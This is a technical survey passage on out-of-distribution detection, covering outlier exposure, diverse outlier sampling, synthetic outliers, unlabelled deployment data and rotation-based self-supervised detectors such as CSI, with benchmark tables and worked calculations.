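Hendrycks and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes that served as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured the AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. The AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall, so unlike AUROC it depends on how common OOD inputs are. For the five example scores used earlier to explain AUROC, both measures are 83%. With ten copies of each ID input, AUROC would stay at 83% but AUPR would fall to 58%. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR equal to the share of OOD inputs, which was about 17% in these tests.

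The average AUPR was 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. For comparison, the main experiments gave 59.2% for the ordinary classifier and 90.5% after fine-tuning with web photographs.

Adding classes also added images here, since CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so this experiment alone doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of amount. Two other experiments separate them better. When all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images served as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, detection hardly improved. Jiang and colleagues also grouped the 300,000 web photographs into six clusters of similar images, then trained two networks with outlier sets of equal size, one drawn from a single cluster and the other from all six. The network trained on all six had a much lower FPR95.

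Outlier variety seems to matter less in the one-class setting. Liznerski and colleagues trained detectors for single CIFAR-10 classes, using randomly chosen CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. More outlier classes gave better results, but even one worked fairly well. A network trained only to tell cars from beavers was a competitive car detector when tested on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, which don't include beavers. A car differs from a beaver in many of the same ways that it differs from a frog or a horse. A classifier with a hundred familiar classes has to exclude unfamiliar objects that fall between them, and training against a single outlier class helps little with that.

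### Amount

The 2018 paper's CIFAR experiments drew outliers from a collection of 80 million web photographs, but the short fine-tuning often used only about 1% of them. Restricting the outliers to 50,000 images made almost no difference. Jiang and colleagues found a similar result with ten ImageNet classes as the familiar data and the other 990 as outliers. Outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 23.8% with the full outlier set and 26.1% with a quarter of it.

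The one-class setting needs far fewer outliers. Liznerski and colleagues used ImageNet-30, a one-class benchmark made from 30 ImageNet classes. They took training outliers from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, after removing the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K. A plain binary classifier needed only about 256 random outliers to beat every earlier method. In an earlier version of this work, *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2021), 64 outliers were enough to beat the best result at the time, an AUROC of 85.7%.

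Ruff and colleagues suggest that a few photographs are so informative because each contains features at many scales, from overall layout to fine texture. To test this, they blurred the 64 outliers to remove fine detail, and AUROC dropped quickly even with slight blurring. This fits their explanation, but AUROC could also have dropped because they blurred only the outliers. The network could then separate outliers from normal images by sharpness alone, without needing to learn other differences.

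Liznerski and colleagues tested the extreme case of training with a single outlier, searching for the best and worst image for each familiar class. On the first ten classes of ImageNet-30, the best images gave the hypersphere classifier an average AUROC of 79.3%, about the same as 32 random images. However, the search picked images by their AUROC on the test data, which someone building a detector can't do. With the worst images, the binary classifier's AUROC was 26.3%, well below chance. The hypersphere classifier was less sensitive to the choice of image, and its results on CIFAR-10 ranged from 43.3% to 77.7%.

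These small numbers depend on the familiar data being simple. In a harder test, Liznerski and colleagues treated all but one of a dataset's classes as familiar, without labels, and the remaining class as the outlier. Both classifiers then needed more training outliers to do well. The number needed also depends on the type of image. On handwritten digits and small greyscale pictures of clothing, the binary classifier needed many outliers, while the hypersphere classifier was competitive when trained with only one.

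### Easy cues and hard outliers

The network learns from outliers only what it needs to tell them apart from the familiar data. If every outlier is a familiar photograph with added noise, the network can reach a low loss by measuring graininess, and the outlier term then provides almost no gradient for learning about objects. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried this, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

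Text has similar cues, such as capital letters and unusual symbols, that a network could use to recognise outliers. For a character-level model of news text, the same researchers converted the Wikipedia outliers to lower case and removed characters that never occur in the news data. Making the outlier text more like the familiar text improved detection significantly in their language experiments. The subject matter of the outliers seemed less important. For the film-review classifier, replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg raised the average AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

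Training outliers therefore need to resemble the familiar data in form, but they don't have to resemble the test outliers. Training the house-number classifier with ordinary web photographs as outliers raised its AUROC for detecting emojis from 96.4% to 99.8%.

Even if outliers similar to the familiar data teach more, it may not be best to train only on the hardest ones, those that the network most confidently takes for familiar inputs. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave hard outliers more weight, detection improved on the most difficult test sets but got slightly worse on noise. A network that concentrates on outliers resembling familiar inputs gets little practice with inputs that look nothing like them.

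Hard outliers also tend to be alike. When Jiang and colleagues selected the most confidently misjudged images from their six clusters, nearly twice as many came from one cluster as from another. For very small outlier sets, closeness to the familiar class may even be a disadvantage. In the single-image search, images with colours similar to that class were more common among the worst choices than among the best.

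### Selecting outliers with DOS

Diverse outlier sampling (DOS), the method of Jiang and colleagues, looks for outliers that are both hard and varied. It uses a reject class, the extra output that the network learns to assign to outliers. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of familiar images and a larger group of candidate outliers.
2. The current network computes a feature vector and a reject probability for each candidate.
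3. The program rescales every feature vector to length 1 and groups the candidates with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of several cluster centres and moves the centres until the groups fit well. The number of clusters equals the number of familiar images in the batch, which was 64.
4. From each cluster, the program picks the candidate with the lowest reject probability.
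5. The network trains on the familiar batch and the 64 selected outliers.

If a cluster holds three candidates with reject probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the third one goes into training, because the network is most wrong about it. The other clusters supply different kinds of image, even if the network already rejects them easily. Rescaling the feature vectors matters because familiar-looking images tend to have longer ones, and k-means would otherwise partly group the candidates by length instead of content.

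The clusters change as the network learns, so the method needs no labels for the outliers and no separate pretrained network. The table compares the average FPR95 of several ways to select outliers. The first three rows use the same reject-class loss.

| Selection | CIFAR-100, web photographs | CIFAR-100, shrunken ImageNet | Ten ImageNet classes, other 990 as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.9% | 7.6% | 28.5% |
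| Hardest only | 50.2% | 8.0% | 52.6% |
| DOS | 24.4% | 3.2% | 20.7% |
| Random, with the outlier exposure loss | 47.1% | 10.0% | 23.8% |

In all three cases, DOS was best and choosing only the hardest outliers was worse than choosing at random. With web photographs as the outlier data, DOS's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 75.5%, almost the same as the ordinary classifier's 75.6%. But this detector did worse than random selection on photographs of places, accepting 59.6% of OOD images compared with 54.9%. On the ImageNet task, DOS's AUROC was practically the same as ordinary outlier exposure's (96.8% and 96.7%).

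Clustering took about 12% of each training step's time on CIFAR-100, and DOS needed fewer epochs to reach its best performance. Selection helped most with the weaker outlier set, where it cut FPR95 by 15.5 points compared with choosing outliers at random. Switching to the better set helped even more, so a builder who can get better outliers should probably do that first.

### Where random photographs do not help

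Random photographs are poor training outliers when the anomalies are small changes to a familiar object. MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufactured goods, has photographs of intact screws, bottles and wires for training and includes defective ones for testing. Liznerski and colleagues trained detectors on it with ImageNet-22K images as outliers. The hypersphere classifier had an AUROC of about 70% and the binary classifier 66%, while a specialised method based on pretrained features reached about 99%. Adding more outliers made very little difference. A network can tell screws from photographs of cats just by recognising screws, and it can recognise a screw even when the thread is damaged.

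Textures were also difficult. On a dataset with 47 kinds of texture, such as "cracked" and "braided", both classifiers reached about 73%, compared with 57% for Deep SVDD, which uses no outliers. The number of outliers again had little effect. Photographs of objects probably help a network distinguish textures from other images, but not from one another.

Large-scale classification is another difficult case. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained classifiers on ImageNet-1K and on bird species. They used two sources of outliers, Places (scene photographs) and YFCC15M (about 15 million Flickr photographs). They used the highest logit as the score and tested on unseen classes, divided into easier and harder ones. The table gives AUROC for the easier classes.

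| Training | ImageNet-1K | Bird species |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 80.3% | 88.3% |
| Outlier exposure with Places | 82.4% | 79.2% |
| Outlier exposure with YFCC15M | 79.4% | 75.2% |

Places helped slightly on ImageNet-1K, but both Places and YFCC15M made the bird detector much worse. A classifier that learns to separate birds from scenery may lose some of the detail it needs to tell species apart. YFCC15M is also a problematic outlier set because its random Flickr photographs are likely to include many dogs, cars and other classes from ImageNet-1K.

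Wang and colleagues argue that outlier exposure does well on the small CIFAR benchmarks largely because the training outliers resemble the test outliers. As evidence, they show that both groups produce similar maximum activations in the network's last block, whereas the groups overlap less at ImageNet scale. This is suggestive, but a network that had learned to respond weakly to all kinds of outliers would show the same pattern, so the similarity could be a result of good detection as well as a cause of it.

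A specialised domain isn't always an obstacle. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested detectors for a five-class apple-leaf disease classifier trained on about 8,500 images. The training outliers were 1,600 varied photographs from ImageNet-O, a set of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers.

| Training and score | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
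|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes/no output for each disease class, no outliers | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra class for outliers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The outliers clearly helped, and classification accuracy stayed between 92% and 95% for all of these methods. Shah gives the ordinary classifier's AUROC on flowers as 41.5% in the main results and 58% in a later analysis, so the exact gain is uncertain. On flowers, however, most of the improvement from outlier exposure could be had without outliers. Replacing the softmax with separate outputs, which allowed the classifier to reject every class, raised AUROC to 79.4%.

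Shah treats the extra class as an upper bound because it assumes labelled outliers from the start. But both methods used the same 1,600 outlier images, so the difference between them must come from the training. The extra-class network started from ImageNet weights and trained at the normal learning rate, while outlier exposure only adjusted the already trained leaf classifier, at a much lower rate. With a higher rate and a large outlier weight, outlier exposure made predictions on the familiar leaves uniform too. Training with outlier exposure from the beginning, which worked well on CIFAR-10 in 2018, did not converge reliably on this smaller dataset.

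The near-perfect scores may also be partly due to the test. All the familiar images are close-ups of apple leaves, so a network can reject flowers by recognising apple leaves in general. An apple leaf with an unknown disease would be harder to reject and more like the defective screws in MVTec-AD, but none of the three test sets includes one.

### Collected and generated outliers

When suitable outliers are hard to find, a program can generate them. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an early method that trains the classifier together with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The GAN is meant to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary, and the classifier is trained to give them low confidence. This table reports false alarms as OOD-based FPR95 values.

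| | CIFAR-10: AUROC | False alarms | CIFAR-100: AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 88.1% | 32.3% | 67.2% | 66.6% |
| GAN outliers | 89.6% | 37.3% | 69.3% | 66.2% |
| GAN outliers, then web photographs | 97.2% | 11.8% | 77.9% | 49.0% |

The generated images raised AUROC by only about two points, and on CIFAR-10 they increased the false-alarm rate. Adding real photographs helped much more. The last row combines both kinds of outlier, so it shows what the photographs add to the generated images, not how the two compare separately. The comparison was also less favourable to the GAN than its inventors' own tests, because the inventors tuned the method for each kind of test outlier, while Hendrycks and colleagues used one setting throughout. They didn't try the GAN on larger photographs or text, because it could not generate these reliably.

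Image generators have improved greatly since then. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, used one to insert unusual objects into real street photographs. Their task was object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object and classifies it. Such networks normally learn to treat unknown objects as background, so a sheep on the road may get no box and therefore no OOD score.

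One method starts by prompting ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, which produced a list of 90, including animals and household items. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, then paints one of these objects over a familiar object or onto an empty stretch of road. The result does not always match the prompt, so it is checked by Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description. If Grounding DINO finds the requested object, the program draws a tight box around it and labels it as an outlier. If Stable Diffusion has painted another car where a car used to be, the program restores the original image. If there is no object, the program drops the box. The detector then trains on real and inserted objects together, with one extra class for outliers.

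Detection tasks use average precision (AP), which rises when the detector finds more of the objects, makes fewer false detections and draws more accurate boxes. On three test sets of real street anomalies, the best versions of this method reached APs of 57.6%, 29.4% and 39.2%. The strongest earlier method, which uses text prompts to search for unusual objects and does not train on outliers, reached 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7%.

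Ilyas and colleagues also varied the share of inserted outliers they kept, using a smaller detector. RoadObstacle has objects lying on roads, RoadAnomaly has varied web photographs, and LostAndFound has small objects on German streets.

| Outliers kept | AP, familiar objects | AP, LostAndFound | AP, RoadObstacle | AP, RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 29.9% | 46.4% | 26.1% |
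| 50% | 39.9% | 30.4% | 48.2% | 26.2% |
| 100% | 38.7% | 32.2% | 48.7% | 26.0% |

As with collected outliers, a modest number of generated outliers gives most of the benefit. Adding more slowly reduces performance on familiar objects, particularly rare classes that the generator paints over. AP fell from 35.8% to 32.3% for bicycles but by only about one point for cars.

Labelling mistakes did more harm. The generator repainted 1,307 cars as cars, and without the check these would have been labelled as outliers. Training with the wrong labels gave an AP of 51.0% for cars, compared with 54.7% with the correct labels restored. Generated data therefore still needs checking, though another model can do much of this work. Ilyas and colleagues did not train the same detector on collected outliers, so their results show that generated outliers can now work well, but not that they are better than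 real ones.

### Unlabelled data from deployment

A system in use receives a stream of inputs that may include the very outliers its builder cares about. Nobody has labelled them, and most are probably familiar. The usual model of such data is a mixture:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

where π is the unknown share of outliers. Using the whole stream as outliers would train the detector to reject familiar inputs, so a method has to separate the two groups or limit the damage.

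*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to separate outliers from familiar images in an unlabelled stream. The gradient for an image describes how the network's weights would have to change to fit that image better. Medix trains a classifier on the labelled familiar data and computes the average gradient there as a reference. It then computes a gradient for each unlabelled image, using the classifier's own prediction as the label, and takes the median of these gradients separately for each weight. The more outliers the stream contains, the further this median lies from the reference. Medix therefore finds the images whose removal brings the median closer to the reference, removes a fixed number of the most influential ones, and repeats until further removals make little difference. The removed images become the training outliers for a binary detector.

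For example, take a network with one weight, a reference gradient of 0, and five unlabelled images with gradients of −1, 0, 1, 5 and 6. The median is 1. Removing the image at 5 or the one at 6 lowers it to 0.5, while removing any other image raises it to at least 2.5. Medix removes the images at 5 and 6. The median of the remaining three is 0, which equals the reference gradient, so the search can stop. The median is useful because a single extreme value hardly moves it. If the last gradient were 600 instead of 6, the median would still be 1, but the mean would be 121.

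Abbas and colleagues prove a limit on the share of familiar images that an ideal version of this filter wrongly removes. With m unlabelled images, the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{2}{(1-\pi)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}} + \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

For 10,000 images, 10% outliers and δ = 0.05, the first term is 3.4% and the second 11.1%, so the limit is 14.5%. The ideal filter removes exactly as many images as there are outliers, about 1,000 here. Any filter that removes that many satisfies the bound, even if none of them are outliers, because 1,000 is only 11.1% of the 9,000 familiar images. The paper also gives a bound for the OOD images, but the experiments are better evidence that the filter works. On average, Medix had a lower FPR95 than WOODS, an earlier method for mixed data, by 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 points on CIFAR-10.

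WOODS trains the detector on unlabelled data without deciding which individual images are outliers. The detector learns to reject as much of this data as possible while keeping false alarms on the labelled familiar data below a set limit, such as 5%, and the classification loss below another. The familiar images in the unlabelled data resemble the labelled ones, so the detector can't reject many of them without exceeding the false-alarm limit.

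In the leaf-disease study, Shah gave WOODS a roughly equal mixture of unlabelled leaves and ImageNet-O photographs. Its AUROC was 77.7% on cars, 87.4% on textures and 76.2% on flowers. Outlier exposure with a clean set of the same photographs scored between 6 and 10 points higher. Overall, WOODS did no better than the classifier with separate outputs, which used no outliers. WOODS was also difficult to train. With the first settings, validation accuracy fell by 20%, and Shah had to loosen the false-alarm limit to 10% and cap one of the penalties.

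The optimum of the outlier exposure loss, derived earlier, gives an idea of what mistaken assignments cost. Suppose that a share ε of the outlier set consists of familiar images, spread over the classes in the same proportions as the familiar data. For a familiar image with a certain label and no real outliers nearby, the best top probability is then

$$\frac{1+\lambda\varepsilon/K}{1+\lambda\varepsilon}$$

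With ten classes, λ = 0.5 and half of the outlier set made up of mislabelled in-distribution images, the optimal probability for an in-distribution image's correct class is 0.82 instead of 1. The drop is the same for all in-distribution images, so their ranking against real outliers need not change.

Mistakes that fall mostly on one class are much worse. If a class makes up 2% of the familiar data but 20% of the outlier set, its images are ten times as dense among the outliers, and their best top probability is only 0.25, so the detector would flag most of them. Filters that pick out unusual inputs are likely to make these mistakes, because rare familiar classes look unusual too. A builder should therefore check the false-alarm rate for each class as well as the average.

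### Checks before training

The first check is whether the outlier set contains in-distribution classes. ImageNet and CIFAR-100 both include tigers and lions, so a network trained on one with the other as outliers gets conflicting targets for these animals unless the builder removes them from the outlier set. Hendrycks and colleagues removed from their web photographs every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. This is only a minimum, because other pictures of the same classes can remain. Comparing class names can also miss overlap. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 officially share no classes, but CIFAR-10 has trucks and CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks.

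The test outliers need the same check, since a fair test has to use classes that are new to the detector. Ilyas and colleagues show how to measure the effect of overlap that is hard to avoid. Of their 90 inserted object types, 20 also occurred in the test sets. They retrained the detectors without these 20, then without 20 unrelated types instead, to measure the effect of a shorter list alone. For the detector based on Grounding DINO, AP on LostAndFound fell from 29.2% to 25.6% without the overlapping types and to 25.1% without the unrelated ones. The loss therefore came from less variety, and the overlap had not inflated the result.

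Familiar images and outliers should also go through the same processing, including cropping, resizing and compression. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with the shrunken ImageNet, the network may have learned to recognise traces of resizing. Two of their six test sets also consist of resized photographs, and on these the FPR95 of outlier exposure fell from 45.7% and 48.6% to zero. On the other four, the average still fell from 47.1% to 15.0%, so resizing can't explain the whole improvement. A builder can test whether a detector has learned the processing instead of the content by putting some familiar images through the outliers' processing steps and checking whether the detector flags them.

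Finally, the data has to be available and suitable. Many early results used 80 Million Tiny Images, which contains offensive material and, as Jiang and colleagues note, is permanently offline. They used a published subset of 300,000 images instead, so their figures aren't directly comparable with results from the full collection. Liznerski and colleagues add that outlier images can also bias a detector towards flagging particular things as abnormal, which matters in uses such as surveillance. A person can check a set of 256 images for such problems, which isn't feasible with 80 million.

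## Training a detector on a self-supervised pretext task

Golan and El-Yaniv designed their pretext-task detector for the one-class setting, so it needs neither class labels nor outliers.

### Identifying geometric transformations

Their 72 transformations combine four choices: whether to mirror the image, whether to shift it left or right by a quarter of its width, whether to shift it up or down by a quarter of its height, and which of four rotations to apply. Reflected pixels fill the gaps that a shift leaves. The program applies all 72 transformations to every familiar image and labels each result with the number of its transformation. This turns the 5,000 training photographs of horses in CIFAR-10 into 360,000 labelled images. A network with 72 outputs then trains on them with the ordinary classification loss.

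At test time, the program makes the same 72 versions of the new image, and the network returns 72 probabilities for each version. Early in the project, Golan and El-Yaniv averaged the probabilities of the correct answers:

$$\hat n(x) = \frac{1}{72}\sum_{i=1}^{72} p_i(T_i(x))$$

Here T_i(x) is the image after transformation i, and p_i is the probability the network assigns to transformation i. A high value means the image is familiar.

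Their final score also uses the probabilities of the wrong answers. For each transformation, they fit a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over lists of probabilities) to the network's outputs on the familiar training images. The fit gives a parameter α_ij for each transformation i and each possible answer j. Apart from a constant, the score is the log-likelihood of the new image's outputs:

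$$n(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}(\alpha_{ij}-1)\,\log p_j(T_i(x))$$

The formula treats the outputs for the 72 versions as independent, which they normally aren't.

The simple average and the Dirichlet score can disagree when the network is unusually confident. Suppose a network can barely tell familiar images from their mirror images, and the fitted parameters for an unmirrored image are 5 for "not mirrored" and 4 for "mirrored". An output of 57% for the correct answer contributes 4 ln 0.57 + 3 ln 0.43 = −4.8 to the Dirichlet score, the highest possible value. An output of 99% contributes −13.9, because familiar images hardly ever produce it. The simple average would treat the image with the 99% output as more familiar. In practice, the simple average did only slightly worse than the Dirichlet score.

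Golan and El-Yaniv trained a separate detector for each class and tested it on the other classes of the same dataset. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Dataset | Best earlier method | 72 transformations |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-100, in 20 groups of classes | 63.1% | 78.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothing | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| Photographs of cats and dogs | 52.5% | 88.8% |

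The gain is largest for cats and dogs, where the earlier methods were barely better than guessing. On every dataset except CIFAR-10, the best earlier method was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the familiar data. Golan and El-Yaniv chose the support vector machine's settings using the test results, which gave it an advantage.

The detector still did poorly on some familiar classes. When the familiar class was CIFAR-100's "non-insect invertebrates", its AUROC was 58.0%, below the 65.0% of a support vector machine using raw pixels. This group ranges from crabs to worms, and Golan and El-Yaniv suspect that variety within the familiar class makes the task harder.

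In their 2019 paper on self-supervision, Hendrycks and colleagues split the task into three, giving the network separate outputs for the rotation, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. They dropped the mirroring, which left 36 versions of each image. The average AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 was 90.1%. Their network was also deeper than Golan and El-Yaniv's, so the separate outputs may not explain the whole improvement.

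### Adding a rotation output to a classifier

A classifier can learn a pretext task alongside its labelled classes. Golan and El-Yaniv added a second output that predicted which of their 72 transformations had been applied to an image, and they detected OOD images from that output alone. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and shrunken ImageNet photographs as outliers, their method reached an AUROC of 95.7%, compared with 92.1% for ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues.

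That test was easier than it looks. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found that faulty resizing had left artificial noise in these outliers. A score that measures only the smoothness of an image, without any network, separated them from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 90.5%. On correctly resized ImageNet photographs, its AUROC was 52.8%.

Hendrycks and colleagues use only the four rotations, but they keep both outputs at test time. The network computes a feature vector just before its class output, and a second output layer turns the same vector into four rotation probabilities. For an image x of class y, the loss is

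$$-\log p(y|x)\;-\sum_{r\in\{0^\circ,90^\circ,180^\circ,270^\circ\}}\log q(r\,|\,R_r(x))$$

where p is the class output, q is the rotation output and R_r(x) is the image turned by r. Only the first term uses the class label. The rotation terms train the second output layer and also change the shared layers below it, which is how they can affect the classifier too.

This formula gives each rotation term full weight, but the loss in the same paper's robustness experiments uses half of the terms' average, so each term counts an eighth as much. *SSD* (2021), a paper on self-supervised outlier detection, warns that a combined loss like this may need its weight tuned for each dataset. A builder without real outliers could tune it on artificial ones, as the 2018 outlier exposure experiments did for λ.

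In the robustness experiments, adding the extra task raised the classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 72.3% to 76.9% on images with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage.

### The rotation score

To score a new image, the program turns it in all four ways and averages the rotation loss:

$$S_{\text{rot}}(x) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r}\log q(r\,|\,R_r(x))$$

Suppose an image of a horse is rotated through the four angles and the network assigns the true rotations probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.94. The score is 0.05. If the probabilities for an image of a car are 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.83. If the network assigns every rotation a probability of 0.25, the score is ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

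The choice between the logarithmic score and the average probability matters when the network makes one confident mistake on an image, because the logarithm gives that mistake a large effect. An image with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 has a logarithmic score of 1.16, so it looks less familiar than the car. By average probability, it looks more familiar (0.75 compared with 0.45).

Hendrycks and colleagues combine the rotation score with the classifier's confidence in its classes. They measure this confidence by the KL divergence from the uniform distribution U to the class probabilities:

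$$\text{KL}[U\,\|\,p] = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

This is the cross-entropy score from the outlier exposure experiments minus the constant log K. It is zero when the classifier gives all K classes equal probability and grows as the classifier becomes more confident.

The formula in the paper adds this term to the rotation score, which must be a sign error. The paper defines AUROC with higher scores for OOD images, but the KL term is higher for confident predictions, which are typical of familiar images. The term has to be subtracted:

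$$S(x) = -\,\text{KL}[U\,\|\,p(y|x)] \;-\; \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r}\log q(r\,|\,R_r(x))$$

Suppose the animal classifier gives class probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 for the horse and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the car. The KL terms are 0.95 and 0.07. Adding the rotation scores, as in the printed formula, gives about 1.0 for the horse and 0.9 for the car, so the horse would count as less familiar. With the corrected sign, the horse gets −0.90 and the car gets 0.76. The paper's one-class formula has the same kind of problem. It uses the sum of the true transformations' probabilities as an anomaly score, so it needs a minus sign in front.

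The two terms can also differ greatly in scale. With ten classes, the KL term is 3.9 when a prediction gives each wrong class a probability of 0.001, and 8.1 when it gives each 0.00001. That gap is three times the difference in rotation score between perfect prediction and even guessing. With a very confident classifier, the KL term can outweigh the rotation score, so a builder should compare the spread of both terms on familiar data before adding them.

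### Results on labelled CIFAR-10

The table compares this detector with an ordinary classifier that uses MSP. False alarms are OOD-based FPR95 values.

| Outliers | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with rotation | False alarms, MSP | False alarms, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.3% | 99.0% | 8.1% | 1.2% |
| Two-valued (Rademacher) noise | 97.5% | 99.1% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Computer-drawn blobs | 94.6% | 98.9% | 13.3% | 2.3% |
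| Textures | 87.9% | 97.4% | 45.4% | 8.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.9% | 98.9% | 25.7% | 2.7% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 87.7% | 92.2% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 88.5% | 93.2% | 39.5% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 90.9% | 45.9% | 44.9% |
| Average | 91.4% | 96.2% | 28.7% | 16.0% |

Detection improved on all eight sets. The average AUROC rose by about five points across all eight, and by about six points, from 88.6% to 94.5%, on the five photographic sets alone. The artificial images therefore do not inflate the average gain, unlike in the outlier exposure results for CIFAR-100.

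The improvement is uneven, however. False alarms almost disappeared for house numbers, but for CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, they fell by only one point, and AUROC rose less than for any other photographic set. According to the paper's abstract, self-supervision helps greatly with difficult outliers close to the familiar data, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the paper's one-class experiments.

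### The shape explanation and its limits

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the benefit of rotation prediction to shape, which matters more for this task than for classification. Their result on one-class ImageNet-30 supports this. Rotation prediction alone had an AUROC of 65.3%, and adding self-attention to the network, which helps it compare distant parts of an image, raised the AUROC to 81.6%.

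Golan and El-Yaniv also found signs that a network learns the shape of the class it was trained on. They trained a network on handwritten 3s, then gradually changed the pixels in pictures of 0s to raise the familiarity score. After 200 steps, the 0s looked like 3s. Pictures of real 3s hardly changed under the same procedure.

Learning shape is only half of the explanation, though, because nothing in the loss makes the network predict rotation less well on unfamiliar images. Deriving the best possible rotation output makes this clear. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs the true probability of each rotation given the turned image. That image could have come from four different originals, one for each angle, and each angle is as probable as its original is common in the familiar data. With p_in as the density of the familiar data, this gives

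$$q^*(r\,|\,R_r(x)) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{\sum_{s} p_{\text{in}}(R_s(x))}$$

for every r, where the sum covers all four rotations of x. The ideal rotation score is minus the logarithm of this fraction. It compares an image with its own turned copies, whereas the ideal outlier exposure output compares the familiar data with the outliers.

If an upright photograph of a horse is 97 times as likely in the familiar data as each of its three rotated copies, the fraction is 0.97 and the score is 0.03. If someone took the same photograph with the camera on its side, the fraction would be 0.01 and the score 4.6, so the detector would flag it even though it shows a horse. If the dataset contains only animals, all four densities are zero for a photograph of a car, so the fraction is undefined and the loss does not constrain the network's output. As with outlier exposure, detection then depends on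 how the network generalises.

A network is certain to fail at predicting rotation on outliers that look statistically the same whichever way they are turned, such as random noise, because a turned image contains no clue to its rotation. Its average rotation loss on these outliers cannot fall below ln 4, so they score high whatever the network has learned about shape. This probably explains part of the improvement on noise, blobs and textures. Mirroring has a similar effect in Golan and El-Yaniv's digit experiment, where a network trained to tell 3s from mirrored 3s detected 8s with an AUROC of 95.7%, since an 8 looks much the same in a mirror.

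House numbers are better evidence for the shape explanation, because digits do have a right way up. A network that has learned to recognize the orientation of animals and vehicles apparently can't do the same for digits.

A rotation predictor can fail to detect unfamiliar scenes. Tack and colleagues trained one on ImageNet-30 without class labels and used it as a detector. Its AUROC was 89.9% on textures and 87.2% on flowers but only 52.6% on the scenes in Places365. The network must have predicted the rotation of these scenes about as well as that of the familiar objects, probably because many scenes have the sky at the top and the ground at the bottom, which it can learn from the backgrounds of the familiar photographs. A builder can check for this problem by measuring rotation accuracy on a few upright photographs of unfamiliar things. If it is close to the accuracy on familiar images,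 the rotation score will not separate the two kinds of image.

### CSI: rotated copies as negatives

Tack and colleagues' method, contrasting shifted instances (CSI), gives the network a further reason to learn what is specific to the familiar images. It builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar feature vectors for two altered views of one image and different vectors for views of different images. CSI adds shifting transformations, alterations strong enough that the altered image counts as no longer familiar. For ordinary photographs, Tack and colleagues use rotations. Each training step works as follows:

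1. The program takes a batch of familiar images and makes four copies of each, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The code that Tack and colleagues released uses 128 images per step, which gives 512 copies.
2. It makes two random views of each copy by cropping it, changing its colours, and sometimes mirroring it or removing the colour. This gives 1,024 views.
3. The network computes a feature vector for each view. The contrastive loss pulls the two views of the same copy together and pushes each of them away from the other 1,022 views, including six views of the same photograph at other angles.
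4. An extra output layer predicts the rotation of each view, and the program adds this classification loss to the contrastive loss with equal weight.

For a view a and its partner a⁺, the contrastive loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_a,z_{a^+})/\tau)}{\sum_{b\neq a}\exp(\text{sim}(z_a,z_b)/\tau)}$$

where z is the feature vector, sim is the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) and τ is a temperature of 0.5. The sum covers every other view in the batch, including the partner.

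Suppose a view of an upright horse has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and similarities of 0.2 and 0 to two views of another horse. The loss is 0.41. CSI adds views of the first horse turned on its side. Two such views, each with a similarity of 0.6, raise the loss to 1.05. The network can lower it to 0.65 by reducing these two similarities to 0, but to do so it has to represent the horse's orientation.

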